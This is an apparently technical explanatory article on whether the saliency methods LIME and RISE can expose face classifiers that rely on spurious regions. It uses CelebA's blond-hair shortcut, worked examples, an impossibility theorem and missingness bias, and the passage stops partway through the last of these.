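# Whether LIME and RISE can reveal that a face classifier relies on spurious regions

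## Face classifiers, shortcuts and saliency maps

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) are methods for finding which parts of a picture an image classifier uses. Both repeatedly hide different combinations of parts of the picture and record how the classifier's score changes. They use those changes to map the regions that affected the score. Such maps can be used to detect a classifier that gets right answers from the wrong part of the picture. In LIME's best-known demonstration, the classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them.

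Spurious regions are harder to recognise in a face than in a photo of a wolf in snow. Snow is not part of a wolf, so anyone who sees it marked on a map can tell that something is wrong. In a face, nearly every region is valid evidence for some question. The mouth, for example, shows whether a person is smiling but is irrelevant to their hair colour. A map of a face classifier is therefore useful only to a reader who knows which regions are valid evidence for the task and has some reason to believe that the map matches what the classifier does.

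### What face classifiers do

A face classifier takes a photograph of a face and outputs a score for each possible answer to a fixed question. Most current face classifiers are deep neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs for a large set of photographs agree with the labels people gave those photographs.

Expression recognition classifies what a face displays, usually as one of seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from the harder problem of inferring what the person feels, which nobody can observe directly. Two common datasets are RAF-DB and AffectNet. According to *Faces or Models?* (2026), the part of RAF-DB that most researchers use has 15,339 photographs, each judged by about 40 annotators.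 The seven-class version of AffectNet has roughly 284,000 training images, with far more happy and neutral faces than fearful or disgusted ones. The highest accuracies that Georgiou and colleagues list are 92.57% on RAF-DB and 68.37% on seven-class AffectNet. Accuracy on AffectNet is lower partly because of its labels, since annotators disagree about ambiguous faces, and fear and surprise look much alike.

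Attribute prediction means answering yes-or-no questions about a face, such as whether the person is smiling, blond or wearing lipstick. The standard dataset is CelebA, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 such labels. Some attributes, such as a big nose or a slightly open mouth, are confined to one part of the face, while others, such as heavy makeup or the label "male", involve the whole face. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

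A face verification system decides whether two photographs show the same person, rather than assigning a face to one of a list of classes. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a network turns each photograph into a list of numbers and the system declares a match if the similarity between the two lists exceeds a preset threshold. An explanation therefore has to show which regions of the two pictures made them similar or dissimilar to the system. These systems are very accurate. In a 2026 round of tests by the US standards institute NIST, covered in Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, one algorithm placed only 112th on border-crossing photographs but still missed just 1.08% of true matches, at a threshold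 that accepts one in a million pairs of different people.

### How a shortcut arises

High accuracy does not settle how a classifier reaches its answers. The clearest example with faces is blond hair in CelebA. *ExMap* (2024) gives the counts for the 162,770 photographs in the training portion:

| | Label "female" | Label "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

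About 94% of the blond people in these photographs are women, and only 2% of the men are blond. A classifier that judged every woman's hair correctly but answered "not blond" for every man would be wrong about every blond man. Those errors would affect only 1,387 of the 162,770 photographs, so its accuracy would still be 99.1%.

Real networks do this to some extent. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard network on the hair-colour task. It was right 94.8% of the time on average, but 41.1% of the time on the worst of the four groups. Someone who checked only the average would have missed the problem. Delzer and Bender explain that test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs and contain the same correlation, so a classifier that exploits it does well on the test.

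To exploit it, the network must be able to tell men from women, which it can do from facial features. Delzer and Bender mention beards, the shape of the chin and eyebrows, and makeup. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and notes that a blond-hair classifier may draw on the eyes, nose and mouth as well as the hair. A classifier does not have to use this shortcut to label the photographs. In *SpurLens* (2025), the general-purpose vision-language model Qwen2-VL answered a plain question about hair colour correctly for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women. This small accuracy gap does not prove that gender played no part, but it suggests that the problem in the older classifiers came from training on an unbalanced set of examples.

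*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a task's relevant features as the ones that ought to decide the answer. A correlation between any other feature and the label is spurious, even if it is perfect. A shortcut occurs when the model bases its decision on a spurious correlation, though many researchers also use "shortcut" for the cue itself. The correlation may exist in the world at large, or it may come from data collection, as when a photographer's signature appears only on images of one class. The link between blond hair and women in CelebA probably comes from both.

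A network may use the eyes to classify hair colour even when the hair is in plain view, because training rewards agreement with the labels regardless of how the network reaches it. The network tends to rely on an improper cue if that cue is easier to learn or less noisy than the proper one. Hair colour is a noisy cue because it shifts with the lighting, and *SpurLens* includes photographs labelled "blond" in which the true colour is unclear even to a person. In such cases, knowing that the face is a man's helps in guessing the label.

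Whether a region is spurious depends on the task. The mouth is relevant to a smile classifier, but a hair-colour classifier that relies on the same pixels is using a shortcut. Bell and Wang (2026) survey the research literature in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and argue that "spurious" is a judgement, with no fixed statistical meaning in practice. Researchers object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it does harm.

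For blond hair, the four grounds agree. The mouth is irrelevant to hair colour, the cue fails on blond men, a person would just look at the hair, and the errors fall mostly on one gender. The grounds can also conflict, as when a verification system relies on hairstyle. People recognise each other partly by their hair, and hairstyle helps match two photographs from the same week, but it fails after a haircut. Whether hairstyle is a shortcut depends on what the system is for and can't be determined from a saliency map. Whoever audits the classifier therefore has to say beforehand which regions count as proper evidence.

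Shortcuts can also lie inside the proper region. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) finds that other hair attributes in CelebA also correlate with hair colour. About 46% of blond people have wavy hair, compared with 29% of everyone else. More than 8% of people who are not blond are bald or wear a hat, compared with almost none of the blond people. A classifier could therefore rely on waves, or the absence of a hat, while using only the top of the head.

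### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one prediction. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the photograph. Each map covers one image and one answer, so a map for "blond" on one woman's photograph is weak evidence by itself of how the classifier treats other people.

LIME and RISE belong to the perturbation methods, which change the input and watch the output. They can work on a classifier whose insides are secret, because all they need is its scores. Most of the alternatives work backwards through the network from the score. Three of them come up again and again in research on shortcuts:

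- A gradient map gives each pixel the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly.
- Grad-CAM takes the coarse grids of activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) from a late layer, weights each grid by how strongly the score depends on it, and adds them up into one blurry map.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the score among the units of each layer in turn, keeping the total constant, until it reaches the pixels.

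Much of the evidence about saliency maps and shortcuts comes from tests of these three methods and similar ones. It applies only indirectly to LIME and RISE, because methods that hide whole regions can fail in different ways from methods that compute derivatives.

All these maps show positions but not shape, colour or texture, a limit that Serianni and colleagues state for their own Grad-CAM work. If a blond-hair classifier's map covers the hair, the classifier may be using the hair's colour or its waves, and the map would look much the same either way. A map could still show a shortcut in the eyes or the background.

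Whether a saliency map reveals a shortcut depends on whether the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, defines faithfulness strictly, requiring the map to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. By this definition, a map can fail by leaving out a region the model uses or by marking one the model doesn't use.

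A plausible map is one that looks reasonable to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which deals with language systems, warns against confusing plausibility with faithfulness, because a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst kind. This confusion is easy with faces. If a smile classifier relies on something in the background but its map marks the mouth, the map is plausible and hides the fault. If a hair-colour classifier relies on the eyes and its map marks the eyes, the map is faithful, but a user might blame the explanation method because the map looks wrong. An auditor searching for shortcuts wants to find maps of this second kind, which are faithful but implausible, so sensible-looking maps are a bad reason to choose an explanation method.

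### Three separate questions

Whether a saliency map can reveal a shortcut is several separate questions, and a method can do well on one but badly on another. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measures each one separately. The same division applies to LIME and RISE on faces, but the paper's numbers do not transfer, because it tested gradient methods on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

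Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can confirm a shortcut that someone already suspects. They took models known to rely on an artificial cue, computed maps for images containing the cue, and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the cue. They advise practitioners to run a similar check. For example, to test whether a classifier relies on the eyes and mouth to predict "blond", an auditor would compute maps for that answer on photographs of blond women and see how much importance falls on those features.

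Exposing a shortcut that nobody suspects is a much harder task for a map, because the person reading it may not even have an image that contains the cue. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this situation by giving images without the cue to two models, one that relied on the cue and one that did not. If the two sets of maps look alike, the reader cannot detect the shortcut from them. They were pessimistic that maps could expose an unsuspected shortcut, but *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this for some explanation methods.

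Their set-up fits a watermark or a hospital tag better than a facial feature. Nearly every photograph of a face includes the eyes and the mouth, so the auditor of a hair-colour classifier will already have the relevant region in view. But the auditor may have no reason to find importance on the eyes odd, because most people would expect it from a program that deals with faces.

A map gives a false alarm when it marks a cue that the model does not use. To measure this, Adebayo and colleagues gave images with the cue to models that ignored it, and checked whether the maps resembled those of models that relied on it. False alarms may be a particular concern with faces. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar observe in *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization* that LRP tends to follow the edges in an image, and that on most faces it marks all the features about equally. Such a map will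 include the mouth whether or not the classifier uses it.

The false-alarm rate also affects how strongly a map supports the suspicion it appears to confirm. Suppose, for illustration, that a method marks the mouth for 90% of the classifiers that rely on it and 60% of those that do not. A map that marks the mouth then multiplies the odds that the classifier relies on it by only 1.5. If the false-alarm rate were 10% instead, the same map would multiply those odds by 9.

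## How LIME and RISE compute a map of a face

LIME and RISE both run the classifier on many partly hidden copies of a photograph, but they differ in the shape of the parts they hide and in how they calculate a map from the classifier's scores. The shape limits how small a region the map can single out, and the calculation determines how a region the classifier ignores appears on the map.

### LIME

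*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier. For a photograph, LIME first divides the picture into patches called superpixels, because a person can make sense of a few dozen patches but not of 50,000 pixels. The standard software does this with an algorithm called quickshift. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) explains that quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points that cluster together. *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues, 2024) applied LIME to twelve expression classifiers using the SLIC algorithm instead, set to produce about 30 superpixels per face.

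Because superpixels follow colour rather than facial features, one superpixel may include both the lower lip and part of the chin. LIME then cannot score the two separately. *LIMEcraft* (2021), which grew out of work with medical images, reports that noise in a picture can also make the superpixels very uneven in size, which changes the areas LIME marks.

The software then makes altered copies of the image, 1,000 by default. In each copy, every superpixel has an equal chance of being covered or left visible. Thirty superpixels allow about a billion combinations, so the copies are a tiny sample. The colour used to cover a superpixel is called the fill value. Ribeiro and colleagues describe using grey, while the standard software uses the superpixel's own average colour unless the user picks a fixed one. Gaya-Morey and colleagues picked black. The average colour barely changes a patch of smooth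 skin, whereas black leaves a dark patch on the face, and either can distort the scores.

After the classifier has scored every copy, LIME weights the copies by how much they resemble the original photograph. Garreau and Mardaoui give the default weight of copy $i$ as

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{d_i^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad d_i = 1-\sqrt{v_i},$$

where $v_i$ is the fraction of superpixels visible in that copy and $\nu$, the kernel width, is 0.25. A copy with 90% of its superpixels visible gets a weight of 0.98, one with half of them visible gets 0.50, and one with 10% gets 0.02.

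Finally, LIME fits a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which superpixels are visible. It looks for the numbers $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(x_i) - w_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \Omega(w).$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's score on copy $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in that copy and 0 if it is hidden. The squared term is the linear model's error on the copy. Showing superpixel $j$ adds $w_j$ to the predicted score, and these weights make up the map. The last term, $\Omega$, keeps the model simple. Ribeiro and colleagues allow only a fixed number of superpixels to have nonzero weights (ten in their photograph example). The standard image software instead penalises large weights, a method called ridge regression. Garreau and Mardaoui treat that penalty as negligible when there are 1,000 copies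 and about 100 superpixels.

The "local" in LIME's name refers to the proximity weights, which should make the linear model describe the classifier's behaviour near the original photograph. In practice, hardly any copies are near it. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* that when there are many superpixels, coin tosses nearly always hide about half of them. With 30 superpixels, about 96% of the copies show between 10 and 20, and about four in a million show 27 or more. So a LIME map of a face mostly describes how the classifier behaves on half-covered faces.

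Rashid and colleagues found that this can ruin a map. When they raised the number of superpixels in a photograph of a hyena from 50 to 200, the scores of the copies bunched together and the map no longer showed any clear region. Maps with about 30 superpixels should be less affected. Rashid and colleagues propose drawing every possible number of visible superpixels equally often, then correcting the weights for the change. The original LIME paper also describes first picking the number of visible superpixels at random, so the standard image software differs from the paper on this step.

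Default settings also vary between implementations of LIME. The version in DEEL-AI's software library makes 150 copies by default, not 1,000, and measures resemblance with a different distance and a kernel width of 45. Readers therefore can't tell which settings someone used from the phrase "ran LIME with default settings" alone.

### Why many LIME maps show only positive weights

A negative weight means that showing the superpixel lowers the score. Users often leave such superpixels out of the map. Ribeiro and colleagues highlight only superpixels with positive weights because those suggest why the classifier would predict the class, and the standard software marks the five with the largest positive weights. *Assessing the Efficacy of Deep Learning Approaches for Facial Expression Recognition* (Gaya-Morey, Ramis and colleagues, 2024) dropped negative weights from its face maps for simplicity.

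Showing only positive weights can hide the spurious region an auditor is looking for. If a hair-colour classifier has picked up the rarity of blond men in CelebA, a blond man's beard would lower the score for "blond", so it would get a negative weight and be left off the map. If the classifier has only two classes and their scores add up to 1, the user can easily fix this by explaining the score for "not blond" instead. Every LIME weight then changes sign, and the beard appears as positive evidence.

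Marking a fixed number of superpixels causes another problem, because the display looks the same whether the top five have large or negligible weights. Rashid and colleagues note that LIME has no rule for how many to mark. A heat map of all the weights, with separate colours for positive and negative, avoids both problems if it has a scale.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, wanted a method that needs no superpixels, since superpixels may not match the regions that matter. Hiding individual pixels at random would not work, for two reasons. Scattered changes to single pixels can throw a classifier's score off, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $2^{50{,}176}$ possible masks, far too many to sample well. They therefore start from a coarse grid. With their settings, RISE makes each altered copy as follows:

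1. It draws a grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
2. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, so that each cell is 32 pixels wide. Bilinear interpolation fills in gradual values between neighbouring cells, which avoids sharp edges.
3. It cuts a window of 224 by 224 pixels out of the enlarged grid at a random position, so the cell borders fall in a different place in each mask.
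4. It multiplies the photograph by this mask. A value of 1 leaves a pixel alone, 0 blanks it out, and values in between dim it.

The classifier then scores the copy. RISE defines the importance of a pixel as the average score over the masks that leave it visible, and estimates that average from $N$ masks:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

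$I$ is the photograph, $M_i$ is the $i$-th mask, $M_i(\lambda)$ is its value at pixel $\lambda$, and $f(I \odot M_i)$ is the classifier's score on the masked photograph. The sum weights each mask by the score it produced, so masks that preserve important regions count for more. Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[M]$, the expected mask value (0.5 here), corrects for each pixel being hidden half the time. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* divides only by the number of masks, which halves every value but doesn't change the pattern.

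Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two common image networks. They chose these numbers by trial. RISE therefore needs several times as many runs of the classifier as LIME does, and they acknowledge how much computation this takes. RISE's settings vary less between programs than LIME's. Facebook's code and DEEL-AI's library both default to a 7 by 7 grid and a probability of 0.5, though Facebook's code uses 8,000 masks and DEEL-AI's library uses 4,000.

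### The same face under both methods

A made-up smile classifier illustrates how LIME's arithmetic differs from RISE's. Suppose a photograph has three regions: the mouth, the eyes and the background. The classifier's score starts at 0.1, rises by 0.6 if the mouth is visible and by 0.2 if the eyes are, and does not depend on the background. Each region is visible with probability 0.5, all masked copies of the photograph have equal weight, and the masks have sharp edges.

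The regions can be visible or hidden in eight combinations. The background does not affect the score, so the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, each occurring twice. Their mean is 0.5.

| Region | Mean score when visible | Mean score when hidden | LIME weight | RISE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Eyes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Background | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

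With equally weighted copies and no penalty, a region's LIME weight is the mean score when the region is visible minus the mean score when it is hidden. LIME recovers the classifier's numbers of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Its proximity weights would not change this result, because the score is an exact sum of the regions' contributions and the linear model fits every copy exactly, however much each copy counts.

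RISE uses only the first column of means. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares the two methods through the Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting that averages how much a member's presence changes the outcome. Equal-weight LIME computes the Banzhaf value of each region. RISE averages the scores of the copies in which the region is visible but doesn't subtract the average for those in which it is hidden, so the background scores 0.5 even though the classifier ignores it.

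Garreau and Mardaoui show that an equal-weight LIME weight is also twice the difference between the mean score when the region is visible and the overall mean. It follows that, under the conditions of this example,

$$\text{RISE score} = \text{overall mean score} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{LIME weight}.$$

The two maps contain the same information up to a constant, but a reader who doesn't know the constant can misread the RISE map. Software usually hides the constant by rescaling the map so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This works in the example, where the mouth gets 1, the eyes 0.33 and the background 0, the same values as LIME's weights divided by the largest weight.

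Stretching can also mislead in either direction. Suppose that the background did add 0.1 to the score. The RISE scores would be 0.85, 0.65 and 0.6, and stretching would still set the background to 0, hiding a small but real shortcut. Now suppose that the background adds nothing, the starting score is 0.3, and the person wears sunglasses that lower the score by 0.2 when the eye region is visible. The RISE scores are 0.8 for the mouth, 0.4 for the eyes and 0.5 for the background. Stretching sets the eyes to 0 and the background to 0.25, which wrongly suggests that the classifier uses the background. Subtracting the mean score over all the masked copies, which the program already has, would be safer, because zero would then mean "no effect" and regions that count against the answer would get negative values.

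The constant also adds noise. By chance, a background region might be visible in 2,032 of 4,000 masks. It would then score about 0.508 instead of 0.5, because the formula divides by the expected number of masks that show the region, 2,000, rather than the actual number. Petsiuk and colleagues show some RISE maps with speckled backgrounds and attribute the speckle partly to sampling. LIME avoids this noise because $w_0$ absorbs the constant.

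Real classifiers are rarely simple sums. Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the weights LIME assigns for a detector that outputs 1 if a whole shape is visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a weight of 1. If it is spread over $p$ superpixels, each gets roughly $1/2^{p-1}$ (with a large kernel width and black fill), even one that holds only a sliver of the shape. For a classifier that needs the whole mouth, LIME could therefore give the mouth one weight of 1 in one photograph and four weights of 0.125 in another, just because the lips fell into more superpixels. This makes it risky to compare the size of LIME weights between faces.

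### How small a region the maps can show

When a face fills a 224 by 224 pixel image, a 32 by 32 pixel RISE cell can cover both the lips and the skin around them. A mask that hides the lips will nearly always hide much of that skin too, so it is hard to tell from the scores which of the two mattered. The random shift moves the cell borders and smooths the map, but it does not shrink the cells.

RISE also assigns importance to pixels near the ones a classifier uses. With the original settings, the mask values at two points 10 pixels apart vertically have a correlation of about 0.88. If a classifier's score rose in proportion to how visible one point on the lower lip was, then after subtraction of the overall mean, RISE would give the skin 10 pixels below that point about 88% of the lip's importance, although the classifier ignores the skin. This share falls to 25% at 32 pixels and to zero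 at 64. A RISE map can therefore distinguish the mouth from the eyes, or the face from a distant part of the background, but it can't show whether a classifier uses lipstick or the skin just beside it.

A finer grid would help, but it would need more samples for an equally good estimate because there are more possible masks. A 14 by 14 grid, with 16-pixel cells, has 196 cells instead of 49.

LIME maps are not always as precise as their sharp edges suggest. Thirty superpixels on the same picture average about 1,700 pixels each, compared with 1,024 for a RISE cell. Where the colours contrast, a superpixel border may follow the edge of the lips closely, and LIME can then separate lips from skin. If the border falls elsewhere, the map has an equally sharp edge in the wrong place. Ramis, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Facial Expression Recognition for People with Intellectual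 Disabilities*, ran both methods on two expression classifiers, with black fill for LIME and grey for RISE. They describe the LIME maps as more precise and the RISE maps as more blurred, though the two mostly agreed on the important regions.

Some cues are not confined to one region of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", whose predictions cannot be explained by the presence or absence of superpixels. For a face classifier, the lighting or colour cast of the whole photograph would be such a cue.

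### Averaging maps of many faces

A single map depends on random sampling and on the peculiarities of one photograph. Averaging maps over many faces reduces both effects, but heads tilt and mouths sit at different heights, so the maps must first be aligned. Gaya-Morey and colleagues align them using 68 landmarks, which are points that an automatic detector places on facial features. They add 21 more points along the top border and at the corners of the picture.

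A standard procedure, Delaunay triangulation, joins the points into a net of triangles. The same points on a standard face form a matching net. The program moves, turns and stretches each triangle of the photograph until it fits its counterpart, and applies the same changes to the LIME map. A mark on the left corner of one person's mouth then lands in the same place as a mark on the left corner of anyone else's. The averaged map is

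$$H = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{i \in A} T_i(L_i),$$

where $A$ is the set of photographs, $L_i$ is the map of photograph $i$, and $T_i$ is the transformation that fits it to the standard face. Gaya-Morey and colleagues took about 100 photographs per expression for each trained network. They had trained each of twelve designs five times, so they could average 500 maps for one design or 6,000 for all of them. They chose photographs by the answer the network gave, not by the correct label, since the aim was to explain the network's decisions. Ramis and colleagues averaged RISE maps in the same way.

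Such an average is much better evidence about a classifier than one map, but it discards the variation between faces. A pixel's average of 0.5 could mean moderate importance on every face or full importance on half of them, so Gaya-Morey and colleagues go too far when they interpret the average as the probability that the network uses a pixel. A shortcut that the classifier uses on only a tenth of the photographs, with an importance of 0.9 on each, would average 0.09 and probably escape notice. To find it, an auditor would have to average the maps separately for groups such as blond men and blond women.

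Leaving out negative weights also changes averages across faces. If a region raises the score by 0.3 on half the faces and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the full average is 0, but the positive-only average is 0.15, which makes the region look like mild evidence for the answer on every face.

Alignment also works better for some regions than others. The usual 68 landmarks trace the jaw, eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, so those features line up well. They do not trace the hairline, so marks on hair will blur in the average. Backgrounds do not correspond from one photograph to another, so a cue that appears at a different spot behind each person may become too faint to see in the average.

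## Ways a map can misstate what the model uses

The smile classifier in the worked example was an easy case because each region added a fixed amount to the score, and masking a region only removed it. Real networks rarely satisfy either condition. Their cues interact, and their scores depend on the appearance of the mask as well as on what it hides.

### Cues that interact

Suppose a hair-colour classifier has learned to label any woman "blond", and that it detects women by the mouth and the eyes. In one version of the classifier either feature is enough, while the other version needs both. The background has no effect.

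| Visible features | Score if either suffices | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth and eyes | 1 | 1 |
| Mouth only | 1 | 0 |
| Eyes only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With the same masking and equal weighting as in the earlier example, the either-or classifier's mean score is 1 when the mouth is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. For the both-needed classifier, the means are 0.5 and 0. The difference is 0.5 in each case, so LIME produces the same map for both classifiers.

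| Region | LIME, either suffices | LIME, both needed | RISE, either suffices | RISE, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Eyes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The raw RISE scores differ only by a constant, so after the usual rescaling, both maps assign 1 to the mouth and eyes and 0 to the background.

The LIME maps match because of a general property. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that if a classifier is a sum of simpler functions, its LIME map is the sum of their maps, apart from sampling noise and a small error from the penalty. The either-or classifier equals a mouth detector plus an eye detector minus the both-needed classifier. The mouth detector gives the mouth a weight of 1, and subtracting the both-needed classifier's 0.5 leaves 0.5. LIME's default proximity weights barely help to tell the two classifiers apart. If there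 are 30 superpixels and the mouth and the eyes occupy one each, each gets a weight of about 0.47 in the either-or classifier and 0.53 in the both-needed one, so a weight of 0.47 would not reveal which kind of classifier produced it.

A LIME weight of 0.5 suggests that covering the mouth would halve the score, but covering the mouth alone changes nothing in the either-or classifier and takes the score from 1 to 0 in the both-needed classifier. An auditor who checked the either-or map by covering the mouth would see no effect and might dismiss a correct map as a false alarm. The two classifiers also need different repairs. If the developers stopped the network from using the mouth, the both-needed classifier would lose its shortcut, but the either-or classifier could still use the eyes.

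The more substitutes a cue has, the fainter it becomes on the map. If any one of $k$ regions is enough to produce the model's answer, hiding a region matters only when the other $k-1$ are hidden too, so each region gets a LIME weight of $1/2^{k-1}$. This is a real concern with faces, which contain many cues to gender. With five interchangeable cues, each would get a weight of about 0.06, even though together they determine every answer. RISE would give each cue a score of 1 and the background 0.97. That gap is only about twice the typical random error of a RISE score computed from 4,000 sharp-edged masks, so the shortcut could easily go unnoticed among the map's random speckles.

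Hiding one region at a time would be even worse, because it would miss all five cues. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that LIME's weights can equal several other measures, depending on how much each masked copy counts. One is leave-one-out, the drop in score when a single region is hidden. It gives the mouth 0 in the either-or classifier and 1 in the both-needed one, so it distinguishes the two classifiers but misses the either-or shortcut. Another is the Shapley value, which averages a region's effect over every order in which the regions could be revealed. It gives the mouth and the eyes 0.5 each in both classifiers, as equal-weight LIME does.

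For both classifiers, LIME's linear model explains only two thirds of the variation in the scores. This warns the auditor that some cues interact, but it doesn't show how. The auditor could find out by running the classifier on the four combinations in the first table, which is easy when they already suspect two particular regions. But thirty superpixels form 435 pairs, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test.

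### An impossibility theorem

The either-or and both-needed classifiers have the same map but respond differently when someone covers the mouth, so no rule for reading the map could predict the response. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a far more general result of this kind, but it does not cover LIME or RISE in their usual form.

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and its average output on a baseline, such as an all-black picture. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Two popular methods have both properties: SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, and integrated gradients, which adds up gradients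 along a path from the baseline to the image.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary in an interval around its present value and that the baseline sometimes falls outside that interval. Its second assumption is that the set of possible models includes models that have any chosen behaviour near the image and are piecewise linear further away. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

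Suppose that an auditor uses a feature's score to decide whether the model responds to changes in that feature within the interval. Sensitivity is the auditor's guaranteed chance of catching a model that does respond, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of clearing a model that does not. Both are worst cases over all the models in question. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

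Flipping a coin without looking at the map catches a responsive model and clears an unresponsive one, each with probability 0.5, which already reaches the limit. A rule that catches every responsive model with probability 0.9 cannot guarantee clearing every unresponsive one with probability above 0.1. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this limit to spurious features, using a watermark on an X-ray as an example.

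The proof works by changing the model's output on inputs that differ from the image. For example, two models might each have one feature, the brightness of a watermark, which is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline. The first model's output climbs from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0.2 to 0.4, then stays flat. The second model's output stays at 0 up to a brightness of 0.7, then climbs to 1 at 0.8. Every complete method must give the watermark a score of 1 in both models, but dimming the watermark slightly in the image changes only the second model's output.

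The theorem is narrow. In the same example, an auditor can correctly judge from the score whether blacking out the watermark matters, because it matters equally in both models. The theorem concerns smaller changes, such as a slightly different shade of lipstick, and guarantees that would have to hold for every possible model, including models that training might never produce.

To find out whether trained networks are easier to interpret than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects). They varied individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether each method's scores identified the pixels that affected the output most. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients and LIME all performed about as well as random guessing. LIME did better on some tables of numbers, where the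 models may be simpler. In the image experiment, though, LIME added random noise to single pixels instead of covering superpixels, so its poor result there is only weak evidence about LIME maps of faces.

The theorem does not apply to the usual LIME because it is not complete. If a classifier needs three regions at once, equal-weight LIME gives each of them 0.25, for a total of 0.75, although covering everything lowers the score by 1. RISE is not complete either, since its scores for the both-needed classifier add up to 1.25 instead of the required 1. The theorem would apply to a version of LIME that weighted the copies to produce Shapley values, but the default weights do not produce them.

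A method that escapes the theorem can still be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues mention RISE among methods that do better than SHAP and integrated gradients on many tasks, but they add that nobody has worked out mathematically when those methods can be trusted. Instead of using a map, they propose changing the suspected feature many times and measuring how the output changes. They assume the model's output can't change faster than its input, and test whether changes of up to 5% in the suspected pixels can move the output by more than 1%. For ten watermark pixels, about 20,000 model runs detect such a response more than 90% of the time and never give a false alarm. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and by their formula a single pixel needs only five. The auditor must also already have a feature in mind.

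### When the network reacts to the mask

Because LIME and RISE cannot delete part of a photograph, they replace it with something else, and the replacement itself may change the network's output. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call the resulting distortion missingness bias. It arises because masked pictures look unlike the training data.

Jain and colleagues compared two networks of similar size, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects and animals. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture and so needs a value at every pixel. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a set, so it can run with some patches missing. Jain and colleagues removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 photographs, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and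 leaving them out of the input for ViT-S.

When half of each picture was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the picture was gone, they had little to do with the original subject. ViT-S's predictions usually stayed the same, and when they did change, they tended to shift to a related class.

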